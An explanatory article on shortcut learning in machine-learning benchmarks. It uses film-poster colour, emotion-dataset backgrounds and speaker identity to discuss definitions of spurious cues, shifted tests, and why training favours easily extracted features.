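# Shortcut learning in multimodal benchmarks: poster colour, background and speaker identity as substitutes for task-relevant content

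## Multimodal benchmarks and the idea of a shortcut

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns labels to examples made of two or more kinds of input, or modalities, such as text, images and sound. A common task is predicting a film's genre from a plot summary and a picture of the poster. Suppose that most of the horror films in the collection have dark posters and most of the other films don't. A model could then tell most of the horror films from the rest by how dark the poster is, without using the plot summary.

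Darkness in that example is an incidental cue (often called a "spurious feature" in the research literature), a property that correlates with the label in a particular dataset but isn't what the task is about. The events of the plot are a core cue, the sort of property people expect a model to use. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the benchmark by relying on incidental cues and fails when their correlation with the label changes. Two other standard examples of incidental cues are the scene behind a person in emotion recognition and the speaker's identity in audiovisual recordings.

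Multimodal models make shortcuts harder to spot, because somewhere inside them the inputs get mixed. That mixing step is fusion. Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, divide it into two broad types. In early fusion the model merges features of the text and the image into one representation and decides from that. In late fusion a separate classifier for each modality reaches its own decision, and the system averages the decisions or takes a vote. Their own design borrows from both. It turns the poster into a list of numbers h_v and the plot into a list h_t, computes a gate z between 0 and 1 from the two inputs together, and forms

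h = z · h_v + (1 − z) · h_t

so that the poster dominates when z is near 1 and the plot dominates when z is near 0. When Arevalo's group looked at the gates on test films, the plot generally had more influence, with the poster ahead for genres such as Animation and Family. This is useful to know, but it is too coarse for the question of shortcuts. A gate that favours the poster could have the same value whether the model picked up a cartoon elephant or a bright colour scheme.

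### What an ordinary test leaves open

A benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed task and scoring method, so that different groups can compare their models. Researchers usually split the examples at random into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they use to evaluate it afterwards. They often also set aside a small development set for choosing between versions of a model. Holding back the test set guards against memorisation, because a model that has only memorised the genres of the training films will do badly on new films.

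Testing on a randomly held-out set does not guard against the dark-poster rule. The test set has the same mix of films as the training set, so dark posters go with horror there too. This is called a same-distribution, or "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), test.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 films, half are horror. Dark posters appear on 450 of the 500 horror films and on 50 of the 500 others. A model that labels a film as horror only when its poster is dark classifies 450 films correctly in each half, for an accuracy of 90%. If a second model uses only the plots and also reaches 90%, accuracy can't distinguish the two models. A larger test set from the same source would only estimate the same accuracies more precisely.

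Telling the models apart requires changing the link between dark posters and horror films. If half the posters in each group are dark, the poster rule's accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance. If the link is reversed, with 50 dark posters among the horror films and 450 among the rest, its accuracy drops to 10%. The plot reader stays at 90% in both cases, as long as the plots are of the same kind as before. A shifted test is a test set in which such a link is weakened, missing or reversed.

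The idea of a shortcut is older than computers. In the early 1900s a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian, a circus manager and several schoolteachers, investigated and correctly found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then brought in other questioners, put blinders on the horse, and arranged for some questioners not to know the answer. He found that Hans didn't need von Osten but did need to see a questioner who knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right with the questioner in view, and 2 of 35 with the questioner out of view. Questioners unknowingly tensed up as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and the horse stopped tapping on that signal.

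Machine-learning researchers still speak of the "Clever Hans effect" when a model gets the right answers from the wrong evidence. In the horse's public exhibitions, the questioner's posture matched the right answer, so more exhibitions could not have shown which one the horse was following. Some critics complain that Pfungst never managed to lead the horse to a wrong answer by giving the signals deliberately. Their criticism is fair, and it applies to classifiers too. Removing a cue shows that performance depends on the cue or on something removed with it. Reversing the cue and seeing the answers reverse is stronger evidence that the cue itself matters.

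### Shortcuts among other decision rules

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped this and many similar failures under the name "shortcut learning". They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions, such as real use. A decision rule here is the relation between inputs and labels that a model learns in training.

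Their toy example is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star is in the top right or bottom left, and the moon is in the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures that follow this pattern, but no better than random guessing when the stars and moons are in other places. It has learned to use position, although almost anyone shown the same pictures would have used shape.

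Geirhos and colleagues use the example to arrange decision rules in four layers, each inside the one before:

- All possible rules, including hopeless ones. Answering "star" at the sight of any white pixel fails even on the training pictures, because moons contain white pixels too.
- Rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, which means that they give the right answers on the training pictures and wrong ones on new pictures from the same source.
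- Rules that also pass a same-distribution test. For stars and moons there are at least three: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons are smaller).
- The intended solution, in this case shape, which keeps working on shifted tests as well.

Shortcuts are decision rules that work on the training data and on test data from the same distribution, but fail when the distribution changes. They differ from overfitting, with which they are sometimes grouped, because an ordinary held-out test detects overfitting but not shortcuts.

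A shifted test exposes a shortcut only if it changes the cue the shortcut relies on. Randomising the size of the objects would break the pixel-counting rule but not the position rule, so passing that test would rule out one shortcut and perhaps no others. The shortcuts a model can learn also depend on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned the position shortcut. Someone also has to decide which solution is the intended one, which is easy for stars and moons but much harder for film posters.

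In the best-known case outside the laboratory, image classifiers that do well on typical photographs of cows, which mostly show grass, can fail when the cow stands on a beach. A medical case in the same paper is closer to the problem of speaker identity. A model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the model could make a reasonable guess from the hospital alone. Identifying the source and then guessing from how common the label is there helps only when the label is unevenly spread across sources.

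### Three datasets

Arevalo and colleagues released the film dataset MM-IMDb with their paper. They built it from MovieLens 20M, a large collection of film ratings, keeping the 25,959 films that had a poster image. Each film comes with its poster, a plot summary averaging 92.5 words, genre labels and some 50 other fields such as year, language and director. Most films belong to several genres, 2.48 on average, so a model has to decide separately whether each of 23 genres applies. The genres are very uneven in size, with 13,967 films labelled Drama, 2,703 Horror and 338 Film-Noir. The dataset is divided into 15,552 films for training, 2,608 for development and 7,799 for testing, with each genre split roughly 60/10/30. The official test set therefore has the same distribution as the training set, so any habits of poster design in the training films will also appear in the test films.

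The posters carry information about genre. Arevalo and colleagues report F-scores, which combine precision (the share of films labelled "horror" that really are) with recall (the share of horror films that are labelled as such) on a scale from 0 to 1. For Horror, a model with only the plot scored 0.65, a model with only the poster 0.41, and the gated combination 0.69. Labelling every test film "horror" would score about 0.19, so the poster-only model was clearly using information in the posters. That information might have been darkness, a knife or a style of lettering; the score doesn't show which. For Animation, the poster-only model scored higher than the plot-only model, 0.61 to 0.43, and the look of the drawing is arguably what that label describes.

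The other two datasets contain acted emotion. Cao, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, describe 7,442 clips from 91 actors, or about 82 clips per actor. The 48 men and 43 women were aged 20 to 74 and of various ethnic backgrounds. They spoke sentences from a list of 12, expressing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or no particular emotion. Then 2,443 crowdsourced raters each judged the emotion in 90 clips, 30 from the sound alone, 30 from the picture alone and 30 from both. According to *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, the recordings were made under controlled conditions, though the camera's low resolution limits the picture quality.

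*The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) has a smaller cast and a stricter design. Livingstone and Russo recorded 24 professional actors in Toronto, 12 men and 12 women, speaking and singing "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door". The spoken part covers eight emotions (neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised, disgusted) and the sung part covers six. Everyone wore a black T-shirt and minimal makeup, and the men were clean-shaven. The camera was 1.4 metres away and showed only the head and upper shoulders. The actors performed in front of a green screen, which the editors replaced with solid white. Each performance is available as audio with video, video alone and audio alone, for a total of 7,356 files.

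In the spoken part, each actor performed every emotion except neutral in two sentences, at two intensities, in two takes, which makes eight performances per emotion. Neutral has no intensity levels and so has four. All 24 actors contribute the same 60 spoken performances, so knowing who is speaking does not change the odds of each emotion, and a model cannot use the shortcut that worked for the pneumonia model. A model might still benefit from having heard how a particular actor sounds when angry, but that is a different use of identity. The white background is uninformative because it is the same for every emotion.

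Even so, careful studio work did not remove every incidental cue. In the sung part, the melody varies with the emotion by design. The actors sang calm and happy performances to a tune in a major key, and sad, angry and fearful ones to a tune in a minor key. Neutral performances had a third tune, which omits the note that distinguishes major from minor. A model could therefore use the melody alone to identify every neutral song and separate the calm and happy songs from the sad, angry and fearful ones.

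### The claim about all three

Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) write that reliance on poster colour, background and speaker identity "has been repeatedly observed in benchmarks", and they name MM-IMDb, CREMA-D and RAVDESS, with one citation for each. Their paper, *FiLoRA*, is about steering a model with written instructions on which evidence to use and which to ignore.

The citations are to the papers that introduced the datasets. Arevalo and colleagues compared plots, posters and several ways of combining them, but ran no experiment on colour. Livingstone and Russo measured how well human raters recognised the actors' emotions, and Cao and colleagues also collected ratings from people. Neither set of ratings can show what a classifier relies on. Perhaps the citations are only meant to show where the datasets come from, which would be normal practice. In that case, the only references for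 "repeatedly observed" are those in the paper's previous sentence, which cites general work on shortcut learning, including that of Geirhos and colleagues.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of its data. In describing their tests of the steering method, Chung and colleagues credit CREMA-D's varied cast with "reducing identity-specific shortcuts" and write that the balanced recording setup of RAVDESS "minimizes spurious correlations". They are also more cautious about posters in the introduction, where they write that genre classifiers "may rely" on poster colour.

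Each of these three claims might be true of some model on some dataset, despite the weak citations, but each needs its own evidence. Showing that genre classifiers rely on poster colour would not support the claims about background and speaker identity, because the datasets differ. Film posters vary by genre in ways nobody controlled, whereas every RAVDESS clip has the same white background and every RAVDESS actor speaks in every emotion.

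## When a predictive cue counts as a shortcut

Calling poster colour a shortcut is a claim about both what a model does and which evidence it ought to use. Experiments can settle what the model does, but it is harder to establish which evidence it ought to use. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) write in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. A calculation with invented numbers makes the competing definitions easier to compare.

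### A colour rule and a plot rule

Suppose a collection holds 500 horror films and 500 comedies. Dark posters appear on 80% of the horror films and 20% of the comedies. A colour rule labels a film "horror" when its poster is dark and "comedy" otherwise. It gets 400 films right in each genre, an accuracy of 80%. A plot rule uses only the summary and is right for 85% of the films in each genre, whatever the colour of the poster.

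A model with access to both cues faces four situations:

| Plot rule's answer | Poster | Horror films | Comedies | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | Dark | 340 | 15 | Horror |
| Horror | Light | 85 | 60 | Horror |
| Comedy | Dark | 60 | 85 | Comedy |
| Comedy | Light | 15 | 340 | Comedy |

The best guess in every row is the plot rule's answer, so adding colour leaves the accuracy at 85%. The plot is the stronger cue because a "horror" answer from the plot rule multiplies the odds of horror by 85/15, or about 5.7, while a light poster divides them by only 80/20, or 4.

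If the colour link is reversed, so that 100 horror films and 400 comedies have dark posters, the colour rule gets 100 films right in each genre. Its accuracy falls to 20%, while the plot rule's stays at 85%.

Colour can still affect a model that always predicts the genre the plot suggests. If the model outputs probabilities, it should give a film with a horror plot a 96% chance of being horror when the poster is dark (340 of 355) and 59% when it is light (85 of 145). After the reversal, only 59% of the films with horror plots and dark posters are horror, but the model still outputs 96%. Its accuracy is unchanged, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

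Suppose that a third cue, the film's title, gives the right genre 70% of the time, independently of the plot and the colour. Colour and title together outweigh the plot, so the best rule is a majority vote of the three, with an accuracy of 88.3%. When the colour link reverses, its accuracy drops to 66.7%, well below that of the plot rule alone. The most accurate model on an ordinary test can therefore be one that uses the incidental cue.

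### Three criteria

One way to define an incidental cue is by the instability of its link with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) contains a precise version. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and sets two conditions on the label y:

P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core) in training

P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core) in deployment

In training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part gives, but in deployment it doesn't. Poster colour meets the training condition because the plot rule's "horror" answers are right 85% of the time overall, but 96% or 59% of the time depending on the colour. It meets the deployment condition if half the posters in each genre are dark. Taken literally, the definition doesn't cover cases where the link between colour and genre reverses in deployment, because colour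 still carries information there. Colour does the most damage in those cases, so it seems better to test whether the link changes than whether it disappears.

Deciding which settings to compare is harder. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that 44% of them judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data. The papers rarely specified which data. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so requiring one to do so would make every cue spurious.

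A different criterion asks what would happen if the cue changed and nothing else did. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) for the input as it would have been if the cue Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

except perhaps in cases of zero probability. One of their examples is a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. If replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes the prediction, the model isn't invariant to that cue.

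The formula describes the model, but whether a cue is incidental depends on whether changing it would change the true label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) also uses the term in this sense. Changing a poster's colour doesn't change the film's genre, so colour is incidental. Rewriting the plot summary doesn't change the genre either, so for a summary the relevant change is to the events it reports.

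Eisenstein notes that when the label shapes the input, one can ask whether changing the label would change the cue, instead of the reverse. If a studio had made a comedy instead of a thriller, for example, it might well have ordered a brighter poster. In that case, colour is an effect of genre, even though it has no influence on genre.

The remaining criterion is intent, under which a cue is incidental if the people who set the task did not mean models to use it. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Much of the research nonetheless relies on intent. Bell and Wang found that 36% of the papers they examined appealed to relevance to the task and 18% to what a human would use, while only 4% used a causal definition (a paper could fall into several groups). Their example is an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding a tench. "Tench" is the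 only correct label, so the angler counts as irrelevant. The angler is irrelevant only because of the list of labels, since anyone describing the photograph would mention the angler.

### Where the criteria disagree

Night-time brightness correlates with tide height because both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting up the coast wouldn't change the tide, so brightness is incidental by the counterfactual criterion. But the correlation is stable, and Bell and Wang point out that a model could predict tides from brightness reasonably well. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the goal is to forecast tides or explain them.

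Negation can be essential to the right answer even when it is an unstable cue. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence saying that the differential compounds over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. Yet the overall link between negation and contradiction varies between datasets, partly because crowd workers often write a contradiction by negating the original sentence.

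*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to distinguish between predictive cues. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if a feature were different, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. Negation is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model must use it together with other features. A director's name in a film review is low on both, and poster colour seems similar.

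The designers' intent can also conflict with the other two criteria. A drawn poster style is a fairly stable sign of an animated film, and replacing the drawings in the film with live actors would change the label. But if the designers wanted to test whether models combine pictures with plots, a model that recognised animation from the poster alone would get the label right without combining them.

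Even a more technical definition requires judgement. Li and colleagues define a shortcut by comparing two features, such as the colour and the shape of a handwritten digit. They take pairs of images that differ in one feature but not the other, and measure how far the model separates images that belong together. One of their theorems states that if a perfect core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to it. An ordinary mistake on a smudged digit would then imply a shortcut, which makes their definition broader than what most people mean by the word.

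In practice, invariance and stability often go together. Veitch and colleagues trained models to predict whether Amazon shoppers had found a product review helpful, treating the review's sentiment as a cue the models shouldn't use. They arranged the training data so that sentiment matched helpfulness (positive with helpful, negative with unhelpful) only 30% of the time. As that share rose in the test data, the accuracy of ordinary models fell steeply, and at 80% it was below chance. Models trained with a penalty that encouraged invariance lost less accuracy as the share rose, but they were less accurate on data like the training set.

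Requiring invariance can also discard good evidence. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and the added detail makes it more helpful. A model that must not respond to enthusiasm, even indirectly, has to ignore that detail. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model can exclude information that would be useful in every setting they consider.

### From using a cue to failing the task

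Accusations of shortcut learning often rest on three claims that need more support than they usually get: the model uses a particular cue, the cue is not part of the task, and the model therefore has not learned the task.

A model can "use" a cue in several senses. In the film example, the poster's colour can change a model's confidence without ever changing its answer. Reliance is the degree to which a model's output changes when only the cue changes, so a correlation in the dataset can't establish reliance.

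A test designed to reveal reliance on a shortcut can overstate it. Models for natural language inference tend to predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. Joshi and colleagues trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, on a standard dataset called MNLI and tested it on pairs with high word overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first. It got 93.6% right on such pairs from MNLI but only 56.2% on those from HANS, a test set built to detect reliance on overlap. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the errors may have come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

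One remedy is to count the errors that match the cue, as *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does for robots that follow instructions using a camera. In training, each task appears with a particular irrelevant visual cue. The test swaps the cues, pairing the instruction for task A with the cue for task B. The "shortcut rate" is the percentage of these trials in which the robot attempts task B. A failed attempt at task A does not add to the shortcut rate.

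Any disagreement between the criteria is also a disagreement about the premise that the cue C is not part of the task. That premise is plausible for poster colour as a cue for horror, but weaker for Film-Noir, a genre partly known for its dark look. Whether a scene counts as valid evidence of a person's emotion also depends on how the task is defined.

A model can learn the core features of a task and still base its predictions on another cue. Izmailov and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), describe an earlier finding that ordinary training can produce a good internal representation of the core features even when the model's predictions rest mainly on spurious ones. To study this, they keep a trained network's features and fit a new final layer, the part that turns features into an answer. If the new layer can recover the core feature accurately,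 the network had already learned it. Networks also retain spurious features in their representations after learning the core feature well, according to *Complexity Matters* (2024).

Psychologists make a related distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), illustrate it with a student who passes by cheating and a knowledgeable student who fails from anxiety. They complain that researchers readily doubt a language model's successes but seldom its failures. Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain its results. The two positions are compatible if neither a good score nor a bad one is enough to establish whether a model has the ability.

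*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant to the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label. Both are needed, because a model that always answers "horror" passes any invariance test that only changes poster colour but fails a sensitivity test that rewrites the story as a comedy.

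It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that the model's benchmark score overstates how well it would do where the link between C and the label is different. This is what a user of the model needs to know, because core features that the final layer ignores won't help with the next film. The conclusion still requires evidence that the model's answers depend on C and a reason to expect the link to change.

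### The objection that nearly every cue is informative

The premise about the task faces a more general challenge. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language understanding all correlations between simple features, such as single words, and labels are spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

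p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews. But it can appear after a negation or in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader takes the whole context into account.

Real datasets won't meet this standard. Suppose a dataset's builders start with balanced examples and discard negative ones containing "amazing" with probability r. The proportion of the remaining "amazing" examples that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), which is 50% when r is 0 and 67% when r is 0.5. Collecting more examples in the same way only makes the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues found detectable links to a label for a very large number of the roughly 28,000 distinct words in SNLI, another natural language inference dataset.

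These links affected a model trained on SNLI. Gardner and colleagues gave it single words, comparing the 50 words most strongly tied to each label with the 50 least tied to it. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly tied words. They warn that a model may treat a word differently inside a sentence.

Applied to films, the standard would make the word "ghost" in a plot summary as spurious as the dark poster. If nearly every useful cue is spurious, using poster colour is not a distinctive fault in a model. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut also depends on the purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants reviews sorted correctly, but call it a red herring for someone testing whether a machine understands language. Similarly, *Why we need biased AI* (2022) describes recognising cows by their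 usual surroundings as "ecologically rational" in the environment where the model learned to do so.

Eisenstein distinguishes how informative a cue is from whether changing it would change the label. If 80% of comments on pizza in a set of restaurant reviews were positive and 80% of comments on sushi were negative, the food would be as informative about sentiment as dark posters are about horror in the film example. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" does not change the sentiment.

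A cue can also belong to the task without being informative on its own. Suppose that half the positive reviews read "is delicious" and half "isn't disappointing", while half the negative ones read "is disappointing" and half "isn't delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either one flips it. Informativeness is therefore a poor guide to whether a cue belongs to the task. "Ghost" and a dark poster may be equally informative about genre, but taking the ghost out of the story could change the genre, whereas repainting the poster could not.

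Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that removing every such correlation would be a mistake. In a task where the label is 1 if two binary digits differ and 0 if they match, neither digit alone predicts the label, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs as well, so that each has both labels equally often, leaves nothing to learn. They also defend default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive gifts. These are sometimes wrong but useful when the context leaves a question open. By the same reasoning, a dark poster is a sensible basis for a guess when the plot summary is uninformative.

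The objection does show that "spurious" means little until someone specifies the task, but the label is no longer arbitrary once they do. If the task is to identify the kind of story a film tells, in any collection, poster colour is incidental by all three criteria. If the task is to fill in missing genre labels in one catalogue whose posters won't change, using colour is reasonable and shouldn't be called a shortcut. Eisenstein argues that "spurious" can't be meaningfully defined without this kind of knowledge about the task.

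### Leakage, overfitting and social bias

Leakage occurs when a model can get the answer from information that would be missing in real use. If a plot summary begins "In this horror film", a model can copy the label, which it couldn't do for a film that nobody has classified yet. Relying on a dark poster isn't leakage in this sense, because the poster is available for a new film too. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had appeared to beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, but the advantage largely disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

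Leakage and shortcuts also need different remedies. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of multimodal benchmarks, describes how designers withheld test labels to prevent leakage. To expose shortcuts in answering questions about images, which withholding labels would not have done, other researchers re-split the data so that the usual answers differed between training and testing.

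Overfitting, unlike a shortcut, shows up in an ordinary test. An overfitted model might label every film set in a town called Millbrook as horror because the only Millbrook film in its training set was a horror film.

Social bias is unfair treatment, and it can rest on a stable correlation. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups are correlated with toxic comments. A moderation model that learns this correlation may flag harmless uses of "gay" or "lesbian", as Bell and Wang describe, and testing it on comments from another website might not reveal a drop in accuracy.

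Some shortcuts do little social harm. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as a cue. A hiring tool that Amazon trained on past decisions combined a shortcut with social harm. It favoured men, and Geirhos and colleagues report that removing applicants' names didn't help, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

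## Why training favours the easier cue and the easier modality

In the film example, the best guess always followed the plot, which was the more reliable cue. A trained network may weigh plot and colour differently, because what it learns depends on how easily it can extract a cue from the input as well as on how well the cue predicts the label.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how well the cue alone predicts the label in a dataset, and availability is how easily a given kind of model can extract the cue. The darkness of a poster is highly available because a model can measure it by averaging the pixels. Whether the man on the poster is holding a knife is much less available.

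Real datasets rarely let anyone change one property without the other, so Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data. For each example they chose a label y, either +1 or −1, and drew two random numbers: a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s. Each came from a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on the positive side of zero for one label and equally far on the negative side for the other. The sign of each number is therefore a guess at the label, and the predictivity ρ is the share of guesses that are right:

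ρ = Pr(y = sign(z))

A bell curve centred 1.28 from zero gives a predictivity of 0.9, and one centred 1.04 from zero gives 0.85. They then hid both values in an input x of 100 numbers:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input without making it more reliable. A classifier could undo the amplification by giving w_s a smaller weight.

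Some use of the shortcut is correct, because it carries information that the core value lacks. The optimal classifier gives the core value about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut at the settings used in the experiments (predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, and a correlation of 0.6). Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, finds these weights. Hermann and colleagues compared a network with this classifier on an evenly spaced grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. They scored both the network and the classifier from −1, for answers that follow only the core value, to +1, for answers that follow only the shortcut. The network's shortcut bias is its score minus the optimal classifier's score.

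When the shortcut and the core feature both had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. One network that the paper shows in detail had a bias of 0.53. Adding layers increased the bias when the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature.

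Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Hermann and colleagues also analyse wide two-layer networks mathematically. In a linear network, amplification makes no difference. In a network with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative values into zero, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and distance from zero. It can therefore favour a large signal over a more reliable one. They call the bias "inevitable", which may be too strong because the proof relies on several approximations, although the experiments support the same conclusion.

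The next experiment used a coloured circle and a coloured square on a plain image as the two features, and varied availability by changing the size of the circle. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the model relied on it too much even if its colour was the less predictive of the two.

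For more natural images, Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds, which combines photographs of land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. They held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's. Accuracy rose on test images where bird and background agreed and fell where they disagreed, and the gap was much wider than for an optimal classifier. They infer that the background is more available than the bird. This inference would be circular if the excess reliance were the only evidence of availability, but they also altered the images directly. The networks relied more on the bird when it was enlarged, and when the background was partly blanked out, stripped of colour, blurred or overlaid with noise. A network already trained on the large ImageNet collection responded in the same way, although the earlier training seemed to help.

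A film poster's colour scheme, like these backgrounds, covers most of the image. That is a reason to suspect that it could be a shortcut, but it doesn't show that any genre classifier relies on it.

### How an easy cue slows the learning of a harder one

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest features that fit the data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme case, using datasets in which every feature predicted the label perfectly but one was simpler than the rest. The experimenters trained networks on these data, then scrambled features in the test examples and measured the AUC, which is 1 when a model separates the classes perfectly and 0.5 when it guesses. Scrambling only the simplest feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5, while scrambling all the others left it at 1.00. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural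 Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined the bias formally and proved that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer.

A small calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose that colour and plot both match the genre of every training film. A model codes a dark poster as +4 and a light one as −4, and a horror plot as +1 and a comedy plot as −1. The factor of 4 represents colour's greater availability. The model computes

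score = u × colour + v × plot

and gives horror a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Both weights, u and v, start at zero, so at first every film has a 50% chance of being horror.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. With cross-entropy, the most common classification loss, each step here adds 0.1 × 4 × error to the colour weight and 0.1 × error to the plot weight. The error is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct genre.

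| Steps | Probability of correct genre | Error left | Plot weight | Plot weight if colour is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 70.1% | 0.299 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 79.6% | 0.204 | 0.080 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 89.8% | 0.102 | 0.128 | 0.238 |
| 10 | 94.5% | 0.055 | 0.167 | 0.448 |

Colour supplies 16/17 of the score throughout training. After ten steps, so little error is left that the next step moves the plot weight only about a seventh as far as it would in a model without colour. The model assigns the correct genre a probability of 54% when the poster is neutral and under 8% when the poster has the wrong colour for its genre.

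The training films cannot correct this model, because colour and plot never disagree in them. Suppose colour is misleading for 5% of the films. The colour weight then levels off once the model is about 95% confident in whatever colour suggests. By then, the average gradient on the plot weight has shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.095, and half of it comes from the few misleading films. The model still learns the plot, but about five times more slowly. A linear model that trains for long enough will rely on the plot however much larger the colour feature is, which fits the finding that linear models were relatively unbiased. This is not guaranteed for networks with hidden layers.

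*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a version of this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

where s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j* is the network's response to feature j at the end of training. In words, making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two linked features of unequal strength. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this sense combines predictivity and availability, so it can't show which of them is responsible.

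One of the paper's own experiments has that problem. A network learned to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with colours that matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. It scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test, while a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so no classifier could score above 75% from shape alone. Colour was the more predictive cue in training, and an optimal classifier would have relied on it too.

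The paper's experiment on hair colour in the CelebA photographs is better evidence. Only 0.85% of the training photographs showed blond men. A standard network was right for 94.6% of photographs overall but only 40.4% in its worst group. The experimenters added a penalty that discourages very confident outputs, so that some error remains to learn from. Accuracy for the worst group rose to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.6%. The standard network had evidently not used everything in the training photographs that would have helped it recognise hair colour.

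Starvation can also be useful when the dominant cue stays reliable, because neglecting weaker cues protects a model from fitting accidental patterns. The paper illustrates the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every game. A network that follows the arrows makes no errors on the book, so it has no remaining error from which to learn chess.

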